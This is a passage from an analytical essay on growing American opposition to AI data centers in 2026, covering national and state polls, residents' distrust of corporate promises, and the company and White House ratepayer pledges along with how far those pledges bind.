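His argument that the backlash isn't NIMBYism is weaker. He reasons that about 70% of people oppose a data center whether or not they live near one, but respondents in the polls he has in mind were answering about a data center in their own area. Someone who lives far from any data center can still object to one nearby and welcome one elsewhere.

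Garimella also asks why nobody defends data centers. Towns used to put up with dirty factories because the factories employed their residents, but a finished hyperscale campus may need only a few hundred technicians and guards. The benefits of AI that might make up for the lack of jobs are still mostly promises. Gallup's poll found few strong supporters, which is about what one would expect if hardly anyone stood to gain.

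### What residents told Jasmine Sun

Garimella and Mowshowitz rely on reporting by the writer Jasmine Sun, who traveled to towns in Wisconsin and Michigan where people were fighting data centers. For *No data centers in my backyard* (Sun, 2026), she talked to activists, construction workers, planners, politicians and residents. She wanted to know whether most people cared, and whether their motive was AI, energy costs or ordinary NIMBYism.

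She found that residents disbelieved every promise in much the same way, whether a company promised to recycle its cooling water, pay millions in taxes, or create a thousand jobs. Larger offers sometimes made people more suspicious, because they saw the money as a bribe. In Wisconsin, many remembered Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that promised the state a giant factory and built only a fraction of it.

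Sun accepts that data centers are ugly, noisy and hungry for energy. But she thinks these costs are similar to those of factories and solar farms, which meet resistance without becoming so widely hated. She therefore adds three other causes:

- Companies rushed approvals and had officials sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents felt that they had no say.
- The benefits looked weak, and activists told her that a tool for writing emails wasn't worth a data center in their backyard.
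- Americans already distrusted corporations and government, and news stories and videos taught them to connect a local grievance to that larger one.

She heard little about specific harms from AI and concludes that the backlash is "more about populism than about AI." This supports Merchant's view more than Vila's.

Her interviews are good evidence of how opponents reason, but not of how common that reasoning is. She chose towns where a fight was already under way, and people who talk to a visiting writer probably care more than their neighbors do. She also didn't compare these towns with ones that had quietly accepted a data center, where residents might distrust companies just as much.

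Disbelief also doesn't have to be a sign of some deeper motive. It can explain why promises fail to reassure people without being the reason they object. One person Sun quotes says nobody trusts the assurances of Michigan's two big utilities that rates won't rise, because customers have watched both companies raise them repeatedly. That person's distrust comes from experience with electric bills, and the bill is still what worries them.

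### Third Way's swing voters

The think tank Third Way, which wants data centers built on terms that protect host communities, ran an online discussion with 100 swing voters on June 2, 2026. Participants worried about energy bills, water, pollution and traffic. A slight majority opposed data centers even assuming they would use no water and pass no electricity costs on to ratepayers. Most supporters called them a necessary evil (Sagatelova and Becker, 2026, *What's in It for Me?*).

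The researchers then showed the group a clip of the conservative commentator Tucker Carlson interviewing Kevin O'Leary, who is investing in an AI data center campus in Utah. O'Leary said the project would create 2,000 long-term jobs and 10,000 in manufacturing and construction. Carlson asked whether 2,000 permanent jobs in Utah could justify what AI would do to workers elsewhere. Participants overwhelmingly sided with Carlson, including many Democrats and liberals who said they rarely agreed with him. Most participants also found the congressional testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, unpersuasive, and one said, "He's selling his own medicine."

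Sagatelova and Becker conclude that opposition has less to do with AI than with anger at large corporations and government. This is a surprising conclusion to draw from the clip, since Carlson's main point was about AI and jobs. But the one participant whose reasons they quote at length agreed with him for a different reason, saying that a finished data center needs only a handful of people to maintain it. Agreement with Carlson could therefore mean fear of AI, doubt about local jobs, or distrust of an investor with money at stake.

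Third Way cautions against extrapolating from these findings to the whole population. The liberals in its groups were also swing voters, who may be more willing than most liberals to agree with Carlson. The clip matched a skilled broadcaster against a man promoting his own project, and no group heard the same arguments from other people. Still, the discussion shows that the jobs argument, by far the most common among data center supporters in Gallup's April follow-up, can fail to persuade voters of either party.

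### The Milltown Partners survey

The largest survey relevant to this view is Milltown Partners' *Behind the Backlash* (2026), which polled 6,872 registered voters from online panels between May 10 and May 20. It included extra respondents from Texas, Georgia, Michigan, California and North Carolina, where companies are building data centers. Axios reports a 3-point margin of error and notes that Milltown Partners advises leading AI labs. The survey found that 34% opposed a data center near their home and 38% supported one, far less opposition than the 71% in Gallup's poll.

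Attitudes toward AI and large technology companies predicted opposition better than living near a data center did, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026). The firm concluded that broader concerns about AI, Big Tech and economic fairness drive the opposition.

However, proximity is a weak explanation to compare against, because so few opponents knew of a data center near their home that living near one couldn't have explained much of the opposition. Pew likewise found that views differ little by distance, although about 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center. People who don't live near a data center could still oppose one over its local effects if they expect it to bring higher bills or less water. A harder test would compare those expectations with attitudes toward AI as explanations for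 the opposition.

StrategyCorp's *Data Centre Game Plan* (2026) reports that the leading concerns were mostly financial. Rising energy bills were the most common, at 67%, followed by gains that go mainly to corporations (59%), water use (57%), house prices (55%), noise (36%) and appearance (24%). Axios quotes Tom Brookes, a researcher at the firm, as saying that AI is arriving when Americans "already feel angry, insecure and pessimistic." That may well be right, but the survey answers measure what people think data centers do and don't by themselves show that voters with shakier finances are more opposed.

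The survey also provides the test of NIMBYism that Garimella lacked. Axios reports that 49% of voters supported a moratorium on new data centers, 15 points more than opposed a data center near their home. At least 15% of voters must therefore support a moratorium without objecting to a data center near them, the reverse of "not in my backyard." Some of them may only want officials to write better rules first, but they aren't objecting to the location.

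### Opponents who never mention AI

One objection to this view is that most opponents in Gallup's April follow-up gave no reason related to AI. Zac Hill, a commentator Mowshowitz quotes, takes this as evidence that the fight is "at best tangentially about AI."

Mowshowitz replies that people don't know why they are opposed, so adding up the reasons they give can't show the real cause. He is probably right that many don't know. But the same argument would support any other hidden motive equally well. If a complaint about water can really be about AI, it can also be about President Trump or about change in general. Mowshowitz's list of six dislikes is also long enough to fit almost any poll result.

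A more modest version of this view accepts the reasons people give for their opposition. Most people put up with noise and traffic when they value what the building is for. Garimella recounts that Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for Congress in Michigan, described a data center to Sun as a buzzing warehouse that takes a town's power and threatens its water so that someone else can "ask meaningless questions" of ChatGPT. His objections to the building are all local, but his low opinion of AI makes those harms unacceptable to him. A resident who thinks the same way could honestly tell Gallup that water was the reason, and might still have accepted a hospital that used the same amount.

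Many people expect little from AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about its likely effect in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one in which more people expected a positive effect than a negative one. Expectations were worst for the areas closest to people's own lives.

### What would calm the opposition

If Vila is right about the newer opponents, better terms won't satisfy them, because a quiet data center that covers its own costs still runs AI. Mowshowitz would guarantee electricity prices and compensate neighbors for lost property value, but he doesn't expect this to matter much. He thinks keeping people's trust would have been far easier for the industry than winning it back.

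Merchant doubts that friendlier messages would have helped. He faults the companies for changing neither their message nor their approach to business, so on his account they would have to behave differently everywhere, including in products unrelated to data centers. Garimella thinks people would need to see AI improve their lives. This creates a circular problem, because the industry needs data centers to deliver those benefits, public consent to build the data centers, and visible benefits to get that consent. Offering towns more money doesn't solve the problem, because residents see a generous offer as a warning sign.

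Sun's and Third Way's accounts are more hopeful. If secrecy is much of the problem, companies could drop the nondisclosure agreements and let residents take part before the deal is done. Most of Third Way's participants were open to data centers if they believed their communities would receive the promised benefits.

The most effective message Milltown Partners tested was that data centers could save families money through local taxes, investment in energy infrastructure and commitments to keep utility costs down. According to StrategyCorp, it raised support by 11.4 points, more than a message about the benefits of AI did. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is the main grievance, or that arguments persuade hardly anyone. But more than a quarter of these voters were initially neither for nor against a local data center, and they were presumably easier to persuade than the committed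 opponents Mowshowitz has in mind. Milltown Partners also sells communications advice, so it benefits from finding that messages work.

Voters in the survey were less cynical than the residents Sun met. Of these voters, 60% found a pledge to pay all of a project's energy and infrastructure costs convincing, and 64% were convinced by cooling with reclaimed wastewater, though it is easier to find a pledge convincing in an online survey than to believe a developer who wants to build next door.

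The opposition could also fade even if neither side persuades the other. The writer Andrew Sharp compares it to the fight over fracking, in which the drilling went ahead and, he says, the critics mostly forgot about it. Heer (2026), in *Is Data Centre Criticism Sustainable?*, replies that people never came to like fracking, noting that in spring 2025, 51% of Americans still opposed expanding it and 45% favored it. He concedes that the anger over data centers may grow quieter too, since companies can keep building whether or not the public approves.

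## The view that better information or better terms would win people over

Data center companies and their allies tend to see the 71% opposition as a problem they can fix. They think most people know little about data centers and have heard mainly the case against them. On this view, people would change their minds if they learned about the taxes, the jobs and the newer cooling methods, or if a company guaranteed that their electric bills wouldn't rise. The industry's biggest companies acted on this belief between January and March 2026 by making a series of public promises, and pollsters have tested many similar ones on voters.

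### The industry's case

Josh Levi is president of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group. He concludes from the polls that the industry should do more to educate the public, including about its water use and its commitment to pay for its own energy, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. He says the industry supports 5.5 million American jobs, contributes $927 billion to U.S. GDP and generated $204 billion in federal, state and local taxes in 2024.

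A town can't learn much from these national totals about what it would get. The United States has a little over 3,000 operating data centers, so 5.5 million jobs would be about 1,800 per data center. Even a very large campus may need only a few hundred permanent workers, so most of the jobs must be somewhere else, presumably in construction, at suppliers and at businesses that depend on data centers.

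Wannie Park, whose company PADO AI manages energy for data centers, asked Gioino about Gallup's poll, "Isn't that insane?" He blamed "uninformed stakeholders" and an industry that hadn't explained itself. He compared the backlash to the arrival of smart electric meters, when residents told city councils that the meters would spy on them or cause cancer. Park credits education for easing those fears, but people may have lived with the meters for a few years and seen that they did no harm.

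Ben Lorica, who writes a technology newsletter, makes a more careful case in *The AI Data Center Backlash Has a Blind Spot* (2026). He thinks much of the opposition is justified and that the local jobs argument is easy to overstate. In his view, tax revenue often matters more than the permanent payroll, and the deal looks best when the site is an abandoned factory or contaminated land that nobody else wants. He adds that new power lines would stay useful even if demand for AI fell short. He is surprised that the industry so rarely argues in concrete terms.

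Microsoft has a concrete example in Quincy, Washington, where it opened its first data center in 2008 and has since built more than twenty. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the county's property tax revenue tripled over two decades, to more than $180 million, and that Quincy's poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023. The company credits its data centers, but other things also changed in those years, and few towns will get as many data centers as Quincy.

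The idea that people hear only one side has support from outside the industry. Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette Law School poll, told Pluribus News that data centers in Wisconsin have very active opponents and no visible defenders. Political scientists have found that one-sided information moves opinion much more than a two-sided argument. Many people were also new to the subject. Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (2026) cites a December 2025 survey in which only 43% of Americans had heard at least something about data centers.

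However, opposition grew even though many people already believed part of what the industry wants to teach them. Pew Research Center (2026) found in January that more Americans saw data centers' economic effects as mostly positive than as mostly negative.

### What the companies promised

Microsoft published its plan on January 13, 2026. The company promised to:

- ask utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centers, including new grid equipment
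- improve its water-use intensity by 40% by 2030, and return more water to each local water district than it takes
- train local workers, partly through an agreement with the building trades unions
- pay its full local property taxes without asking for a reduction
- fund AI training and nonprofits in the towns that host it

Some of these terms are narrower than they sound. The 40% target is for intensity, which is water use relative to the amount of computing or energy, so if Microsoft met the target while doubling its operations, total water use would still rise by 20%. The tax promise covers local property taxes but not state subsidies. The plan applies to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, which seems to leave out space it rents from others.

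Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, announced its own pledge on February 11, according to Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* addresses both ways a data center can raise a household's bill. Anthropic will cover 100% of the cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers by paying higher monthly charges. It will also work to bring new power plants online to limit increases in wholesale prices. Until those plants are running, it will have utilities and outside experts estimate how much its demand raises prices, and it will cover that increase.

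The second promise is unusually generous but hard to check, since nobody can observe what the price would have been without the data center. The pledge applies in full only to sites that Anthropic develops with partners. Where it leases capacity in existing data centers, it is "exploring further ways" to deal with the effects.

The White House pledge followed on March 4. Trump said at the announcement that data centers "need some PR help" because people expect them to raise electricity prices, according to *How to Rebrand Data Centers*. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the pledge. The *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* lists five commitments. Companies will build, bring or buy the new power they need, and pay for the lines and other upgrades needed to deliver it. They will pay for the power and equipment reserved for them whether or not they use the electricity, which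 addresses the risk that a utility builds for a data center that never opens. They will also hire and train local people, and make their backup generators available during shortages where possible.

### What is binding

None of the three promises is legally binding on its own. Microsoft and Anthropic wrote theirs themselves and attached no penalties. Inside Climate News reported that the White House pledge is voluntary, although Trump had called it "mandatory." Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), companies will "voluntarily negotiate" their rates with utilities and states.

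The promises become enforceable only when they are written into a contract or a tariff, the official schedule of electric rates. State commissions could do that, but "nothing in the pledge requires them to," the analyst Nick Zenkin says in Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug*. It is also unclear whether the pledge covers data centers that already exist or are under construction. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, argues that the pledge "does nothing to help consumers," because states control rates, according to the Kleinman Center's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*.

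In July, according to the EPA, Trump expanded the pledge to governors, state legislators, developers and power providers. More than 300 organizations have now signed, which the White House presents as an answer to doubts about enforcement. The utilities' signatures may make negotiations easier, but this is at best a partial answer because the White House doesn't list the state commissions that approve rates among the groups.

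A few states already have binding rules. *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) describes Virginia's rule, which regulators adopted in November 2025, before any of the three promises. Customers that demand 25 megawatts or more must sign contracts of at least 14 years, put up collateral, and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution and 60% of the generation they contract for, even if they use less.

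Suppose a data center in Virginia reserves 100 megawatts and then uses only 50. It would still pay for roughly 85 megawatts' worth of wires and 60 megawatts' worth of generation. Other customers would be much better protected than under ordinary rates, though some of the cost could still fall on them. Klaus and MacCarthy want states to turn the rest of the pledge into rules like these. (Their think tank, Brookings, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.)

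### How far facts move people

Some of the most encouraging results come from polls that ask people whether a message changed their minds. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), a May survey of 1,010 registered voters, told people that many modern data centers fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to 10 years. Afterward, 37% said they were more supportive and 6% said less, a net shift of 31 points by the center's count. This is apparently the result that Masley retracted because total support might not have changed.

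For example, imagine 100 voters, of whom 25 favor data centers. After hearing the message, 20 of those 25 say they are even more supportive, 14 strong opponents soften to "somewhat oppose," and 3 undecided people decide in favor. In total, 37 people are more supportive, but the number in favor has gone from 25 to 28.

Nearly every message does well when pollsters ask about it this way. The Rainey Center tested eight arguments for data centers, and all of them scored between +24 and +37. The highest-scoring one began by telling voters that people had spread "a lot of lies" about data centers. Respondents may partly be saying that the message sounds like good news, or going along with the question. The water message also did better in May than in the center's March poll, where its net score was +20. The center takes this as a sign that education is becoming more effective, but it could also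 mean that more people had turned against data centers and had room to soften.

Polls that measure support itself find smaller effects. In results compiled by the blogger Cremieux, arguments about costs and benefits raised support by only a few points. The most effective message in the Milltown Partners survey, about savings for families, raised it by 11.4 points. That would help in a close vote but fall far short of reversing a result like Gallup's.

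The content of the message does matter. Rainey Center's *Jobs Wins the Argument* (2026) reports a July survey that asked people to choose between pairs of arguments. The jobs argument won 65% of its matchups, and all three national security arguments ranked lowest. Mike Noble, whose firm also found that voters were unmoved by competition with China, blames the industry's messaging, according to Beecher Local's *Poll* (2026). But in his poll, 63% of Harris voters said that competing with China wasn't worth the strain of data centers. They may have understood the argument and rejected it.

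Describing data centers differently can have a larger effect than arguing for them. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) told voters that data centers power the internet behind telehealth, remote work and streaming, and 49% then favored one in their community and 40% opposed it. The question didn't mention AI. Heatmap's poll the same month found 21% support. The two pollsters used different methods, so the description may not account for the whole gap, but the result suggests that the industry gains more by changing the subject from AI than by teaching people about AI data centers. A developer can't easily change the subject at a hearing, where opponents also get to speak.

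### Guarantees and payments

Support rises much further when the proposal includes a guaranteed benefit. In January, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that 31% of voters supported new AI data centers in their community and 44% opposed them, according to Revolving Door Project's *Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026). When he asked about data centers that would bring a 10% cut in property taxes, support rose to 59% and opposition fell to 18%.

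Conditions unrelated to money also win people over. Climate Power's *Polling Memo* (2026) reports that voters supported building data centers powered by clean energy by 25 points and, in a separate question, opposed ones powered by fossil fuels by 16. In AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), 57% of likely voters wanted to keep out a data center with no AI-specific rules, and 38% did when it came with safety guardrails. Guardrails on AI don't save water or lower anyone's bill, so the 19-point drop suggests that people object to more than a data center's local effects. Both groups campaign for the conditions they tested, and telling respondents that a data center had no AI rules probably made it sound worse.

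Respondents to all of these questions had to assume that they would get what the poll described. Residents at a real hearing have only the developer's word, and those Sun interviewed didn't believe the companies' promises. In a study by the research firm Escalent, data center companies tied with federal agencies as the least credible sources of information on the subject, at 15%. Local utilities scored 24%. The White House pledge therefore came from the two sources people trusted least. Adding governors may help, since voters in Climate Power's poll trusted their governor more than the Trump administration to protect communities from data centers.

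Cash is easier to verify than a promise about rates. The University of Virginia asked 2,642 people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. Among those earning over $150,000, the median rose to $50,000.

These people were about 82% of the sample, so if half of them accepted $10,000, total support would rise from about 18% to nearly 60%. The university calls public support costly, estimating that paying every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That would add 4% to the cost of a $6 billion project like the one proposed in Festus, Missouri. Saline Township's settlement was worth about $6,100 per resident, though the money went to services and farmland rather than to households.

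Survey answers aren't binding, and some people may have named a high price because they expected to negotiate. A real offer of $10,000 each could also look like a bribe. The University of Virginia has since run a four-group randomized experiment to learn which kinds of investment people prefer. It measured opinions before and after, which is a much better test than asking people whether they feel persuaded.

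### Foreign money and foreign accounts

Some in the industry blame the opposition on foreign influence. The American Energy Institute, an advocacy group, claimed in April that foreign billionaires had put more than $39 million into the movement against AI data centers. Its chief executive, Jason Isaac, said this showed that the opposition wasn't "organic or purely local," Beecher Local reports. Others in technology call the backlash a Chinese operation.

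This is probably partly true. Garimella thinks foreign adversaries have almost certainly amplified or funded some of the opposition, and he says at least two reports support this, including one from NPR in June 2026. But he calls the idea that bots drive the movement a convenient way to dismiss opponents without answering them, even though he thinks the facts mostly favor the industry.

Evidence that foreign money or accounts exist doesn't show that they changed many minds. Fake accounts can't answer Gallup's telephone calls, so they could have raised the 71% only by persuading real Americans. They also can't attend a township meeting, and most of the public speakers in the meeting transcripts that Rauh and colleagues studied were critical. A donation from a foreign billionaire may pay for organizers and advertising, but that doesn't make the donation a government operation, and American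 technology companies have far more to spend on the other side.

Masley, too, traces the misleading claims largely to American sources. A foreign government that wanted to slow American AI might welcome the result, but it would have little reason to risk exposure by paying for a movement that was growing without its help.

### Did opposition fall after the offers?

Opposition rose after the companies made their promises. If better terms won people over, it should have fallen, or at least stopped rising. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed in February and March, around the time Anthropic and the White House announced their pledges, and 61% in June and July. In Heatmap's polls, opposition was 71% in May, two months after the White House ceremony, and 75% in August.

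Mike Greenfield, whose firm Embold Research conducts those polls, told Pluribus News that the opposition is "mostly about energy costs." If so, promises about electric bills should have been the companies' most effective. But in Gallup's April follow-up, 15% of opponents mentioned bills or energy costs. Even if the pledge had satisfied all of them and they had no other complaint, total opposition would have dropped only from 71% to about 60%. Klaus and MacCarthy, who support the pledge, also doubt that settling rates would win the public over.

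The test is weaker evidence against this view than it seems, though, because few people knew about the offers. In May, only 9% of voters told the Rainey Center that they had heard about companies signing the White House pledge. Even if all of them had switched sides because of the pledge, opposition would have fallen by 9 points at most. Opposition might also have risen faster without the promises. And households can't yet tell whether a company has kept a promise about future bills.

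The polls show that announcing voluntary promises didn't stop the backlash, but not what would happen if the terms were binding and widely known. The closest case is Virginia, where the share of voters who would be comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review. The 2026 figure came after the state adopted its new rates, but most of the drop may have happened earlier, and many voters may not know about the rates because few read utility tariffs.

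Voters seem to care whether a commitment is voluntary or binding. The Rainey Center told them that the White House pledge was "requiring" companies to build their own power plants, which is stricter than its actual terms. 56% supported it. When the center then explained that the pledge was voluntary, 15% said that was enough, and 61% wanted Congress to make it binding.

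## Whether other polls agree with Gallup

Between February 17 and March 20, 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens whether they would oppose or support new data centers in their area. Only 49% were opposed, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Gallup did all its interviewing within those weeks, so changing events can't explain why it found 71%.

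### Two polls in the same weeks

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, an option Gallup's interviewers didn't offer. The table compares Gallup's results with the full set of answers from Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Answer | Gallup | Annenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favor or support | 7% | 7% |
| Somewhat favor or support | 20% | 15% |
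| Neither, or no opinion | 3% | 30% |
| Somewhat oppose | 23% | 18% |
| Strongly oppose | 48% | 31% |

Among people who took a side, the two polls nearly agree. Opponents were 72% of that group in Gallup's poll and 70% in Annenberg's.

The middle answer could therefore account for most of the 22-point gap. If Annenberg had dropped it and 3% had still declined to choose, as in Gallup's poll, another 27% of respondents would have had to pick a side. Total opposition would then have been about 68% if they had split the way everyone else did, or about 62% if they had split evenly. That leaves 3 to 9 points unexplained, and chance alone could produce a difference of about 5 points between two polls of this size.

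The middle answer is a worse explanation for the gap in strong opposition, which was 17 points higher in Gallup's poll. People who choose "neither" presumably have mild views, so removing that answer should mostly add to the two "somewhat" groups.

Part of the difference may come from Gallup's use of telephone interviews. Its interviewers read the choices aloud and ended with "strongly oppose," and people who hear a list tend to favor the last item because they heard it most recently. Most of Annenberg's respondents read the question on a screen, where this doesn't happen. Gallup's earlier question about environmental worry may also have moved some people from mild to strong opposition. Neither organization tested these effects separately, so their sizes are unknown.

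Gallup's question also mentioned AI, while Annenberg's asked only about "new data centers." That probably mattered very little. In April, Change Research asked some voters a question that mentioned AI and others one that described data centers as places that store and process information. Mentioning AI raised opposition to building them nationally from 51% to 55%, but it made almost no difference to opposition in people's own area, which was 65%. Annenberg's respondents may have had AI in mind anyway, since they appear, from the question numbers, to have answered several questions about it first.

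A June survey by the University of Virginia asked almost the same question as Gallup, including the reference to AI, but offered "no opinion" as an answer. It found 65% opposed and 45% strongly opposed. Annenberg repeated its own question in June and July and found 61% opposed and 44% strongly opposed. Gallup's wording and Annenberg's produced similar results when people could avoid taking a side.

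### The national polls side by side

Most other national polls also found more opposition than support, though the totals vary widely. The table groups the polls by pollster. Its last column gives opponents as a share of the people who took a side, which makes it easier to compare polls that had a middle or "unsure" answer with those that didn't. This is only a rough correction, because it assumes that undecided people would split like everyone else.

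Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news site Heatmap, has commissioned four polls of registered voters. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that all four used the same wording, and hi-tech.ua's *Record opposition* (2026) gives the levels of support in the first two. Rasmussen Reports surveys likely voters, and its *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* has the most recent national result, from mid-November.

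| Poll | Interviews | Who, and where the data center would be | Oppose | Favor | Neither or unsure | Opponents among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025 | Registered voters, local area | 26% | 51% | 23% | 34% |
| | December 2025 | | 52% | 36% | 12% | 59% |
| | April 2026 | | 65% | 25–26% | 9–10% | 72% |
| Heatmap | August 2025 | Registered voters, near home | 42% | 43% | 15% | 49% |
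| | February 2026 | | 51% | 27% | 21% | 65% |
| | May 2026 | | 71% | 21% | 8% | 77% |
| | August 2026 | | 75% | – | – | – |
| POLITICO | January 2026 | Adults, within three miles of home | 28% | 37% | 35% | 43% |
| | July 2026 | | 41% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
| | October 2026 | | 50% | – | – | – |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | Adult citizens, in your area | 49% | 21% | 30% | 70% |
| | June–July 2026 | | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |
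| Gallup | March 2026 | Adults, in your area | 71% | 27% | 3% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners | May 2026 | Registered voters, near home | 34% | 38% | 27% | 47% |
| Economist/YouGov | Reported in June 2026 | Adults, in your community | 60% | 24% | 16% | 71% |
| University of Virginia | June 2026 | Adults, in your local area | 65% | 18% | 17% | 78% |
| ITIF | August 2026 | Adults, in your community | 46% | 26% | 28% | 64% |
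| Rasmussen Reports | November 2026 | Likely voters, in your community | 57% | 35% | 8% | 62% |

Gallup, Annenberg, Change Research and YouGov used quite different methods in the spring of 2026, and their figures in the last column are within 2 points of each other. This agreement supports Gallup's result better than any single poll with a similar headline figure, such as the Decision Desk survey reported by TechRadar (2026), which found 69% opposed and 45% strongly opposed.

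Some well-known polls don't fit in the table because their questions were different. Pew Research Center asked in the summer whether people would be uncomfortable if a new data center started operating in their area, and a majority said yes, but a person could be uncomfortable with a project without opposing it. In September, AP-NORC asked about environmental concern and limits on construction. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) describes a June poll in which opponents also outnumbered supporters.

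### The polls that found much less opposition

POLITICO's January poll is the hardest to reconcile with the others. Bordelon and Miller (2026), in *The tech industry's political maze on AI data centers*, took it as a sign that national opinion was still unsettled, and described most voters as indifferent or even mildly positive. Yet a survey by the Democratic research firm Blue Rose Research, published less than two weeks later, found that 60% would not support a data center in their own community. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) breaks this down into 52% who wouldn't support one near any residential area and 8% who objected only to having one in their community.

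Some of the gap may come from the phrase "would not support," which an indifferent person could easily choose. POLITICO counted as opponents only people who said they would oppose a data center. But undecided people can't explain all of the gap, because among those who took a side, opponents were 43% in POLITICO's poll and nearly 80% in Blue Rose's.

POLITICO's result is more puzzling because its question specified three miles, which is closer than most people's idea of "your area" and so should have drawn more opposition than Gallup's wording. In April, Change Research found 73% to 74% opposition when it asked about property near people's own homes, compared with 65% for the local area.

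The polling firm may be part of the explanation. Public First conducted POLITICO's January and July polls and the August poll for ITIF, a technology policy think tank. The ITIF poll found 46% opposed, while Heatmap found 75% opposed in the same month. The ITIF poll asked about ten kinds of local development, so its respondents may have judged data centers more quickly than people who got a single question about them. The firm's online samples may also draw different people, but the results alone can't show that.

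Much of the support in January was also weak. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reports that nearly a third of the supporters in that poll changed their minds when asked to suppose that local households' costs would rise by $5 a month. That would have reduced support from 37% to about 26%.

The Milltown Partners survey is the only other 2026 poll in the table in which supporters outnumbered opponents. Something about the question on a data center near home, or what came before it, seems a likelier cause than a sample unusually favorable to data centers. Axios reports that 49% of the same voters supported a moratorium on new construction and only 16% opposed one.

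Rasmussen's result is easier to explain. Its summer question, published in Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026), began with the statement that the industry is building data centers "needed to meet the demand" from AI. Calling something necessary just before asking about it tends to increase support for it somewhat. Strong support was 16% in the November poll, compared with 7% in Gallup's and 4% in Heatmap's latest. The effect can be much larger when the introduction omits AI and lists popular uses, as in the Napolitan News Service poll in which supporters outnumbered opponents.

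### The rise in opposition

These differences in method can move a result by 20 points or more, so comparing one pollster's early figure with another's later one is a poor way to measure change in opinion. Most of this problem is avoided when the same pollster repeats a question, because wording or sampling that makes opposition look too low will probably do so by a similar amount each time.

Every pollster in the table that repeated its question found opposition rising:

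- Heatmap's figure rose 33 points between August 2025 and August 2026.
- Change Research's rose 39 points between March 2025 and April 2026, including 13 points after December.
- POLITICO's rose 22 points between January and October 2026.
- Annenberg's rose 12 points in about four months.

Heatmap's and Change Research's polls are not fully independent, because Embold Research, which conducts Heatmap's polls, is an arm of Change Research. A flaw in the company's methods could affect both series. But Annenberg and POLITICO use other firms, and they also found large increases in 2026.

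Annenberg's surveys provide the best evidence that individuals changed their minds, because 1,241 people answered both. Opposition among them rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 16), and a change in who answered can't explain that increase. Taking the first survey may have made some people pay more attention to news about data centers, but that is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

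Pew found a similar change in what people believe about data centers. Kennedy reports that the share who said data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50% between January and August. The share who considered them mostly bad also rose on the industry's strongest points, from 15% to 24% for local jobs and from 12% to 21% for local tax revenue.

Heatmap's polls suggest that opinion changed in two stages. Between August 2025 and February 2026, support fell by 16 points, opposition rose by only 9, and the unsure share grew. By May, opposition had risen another 20 points, while the unsure share had fallen by about 13 and support by 6. These figures fit a pattern in which many supporters first became unsure and many unsure people then became opponents, but they are net changes, so they don't show how any individual's views changed.

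Nearly all the growth was in strong opposition. In Heatmap's polls, it rose from 24% to 61% in a year, while the share who were somewhat opposed fell slightly. Annenberg found a smaller shift in the same direction, with strong opposition up 13 points and mild opposition down 2.

The polls don't clearly show that the rise has ended. Heatmap's increase slowed to 4 points between May and August, which could mean few persuadable people were left. But POLITICO found a further 9-point rise between July and October, to its highest level so far. POLITICO credits the October poll to PF Global, also based in London, but treats all the results as one series. Rasmussen's figure rose from 52% in the summer to 57% in November, only slightly more than chance would usually produce. The Economist/YouGov poll rose from 60% to nearly two-thirds by the end of August, according to YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds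 of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026).

Gallup does not appear to have asked its question again as of early December 2026. It repeats its environment survey every March, so March 2027 would be the natural time to ask again. If opposition had risen among Gallup's respondents as it did among Annenberg's, a repeat in the summer would have found about 80% opposed. The Decision Desk and YouGov results suggest the figure would have been lower than that.

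### Near home, or anywhere?

Change Research also asked about building data centers across the United States, which Gallup didn't. This makes it possible to estimate how many opponents are strict NIMBYs, who object only to a local data center.

In March 2025, 26% of voters opposed data centers in their local area and 14% opposed building them nationally. If nearly everyone who opposed them nationally also opposed them locally, about 12% of voters objected only to local ones, or almost half of local opponents. By April 2026, local opposition had reached 65% and national opposition was 51% to 55%, depending on the wording. On the same assumption, 10% to 14% of voters then objected only to local data centers, or roughly a fifth of local opponents.

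The strict NIMBY group therefore hardly grew, while the number who opposed data centers everywhere roughly quadrupled. Some people counted as NIMBYs may have had no view on national construction, so the true share who would welcome a data center elsewhere could be even smaller. Gallup's description of the public mood as "not in my backyard" would have fit better a year earlier.

### State polls

Washington Post-Schar School polls found that the share of Virginia voters opposed to a new data center nearby rose from under 25% in 2023 to 59% in April 2026. Virginia has had large data centers for longer than almost anywhere else, so the increase can't be just alarm in places getting their first proposal.

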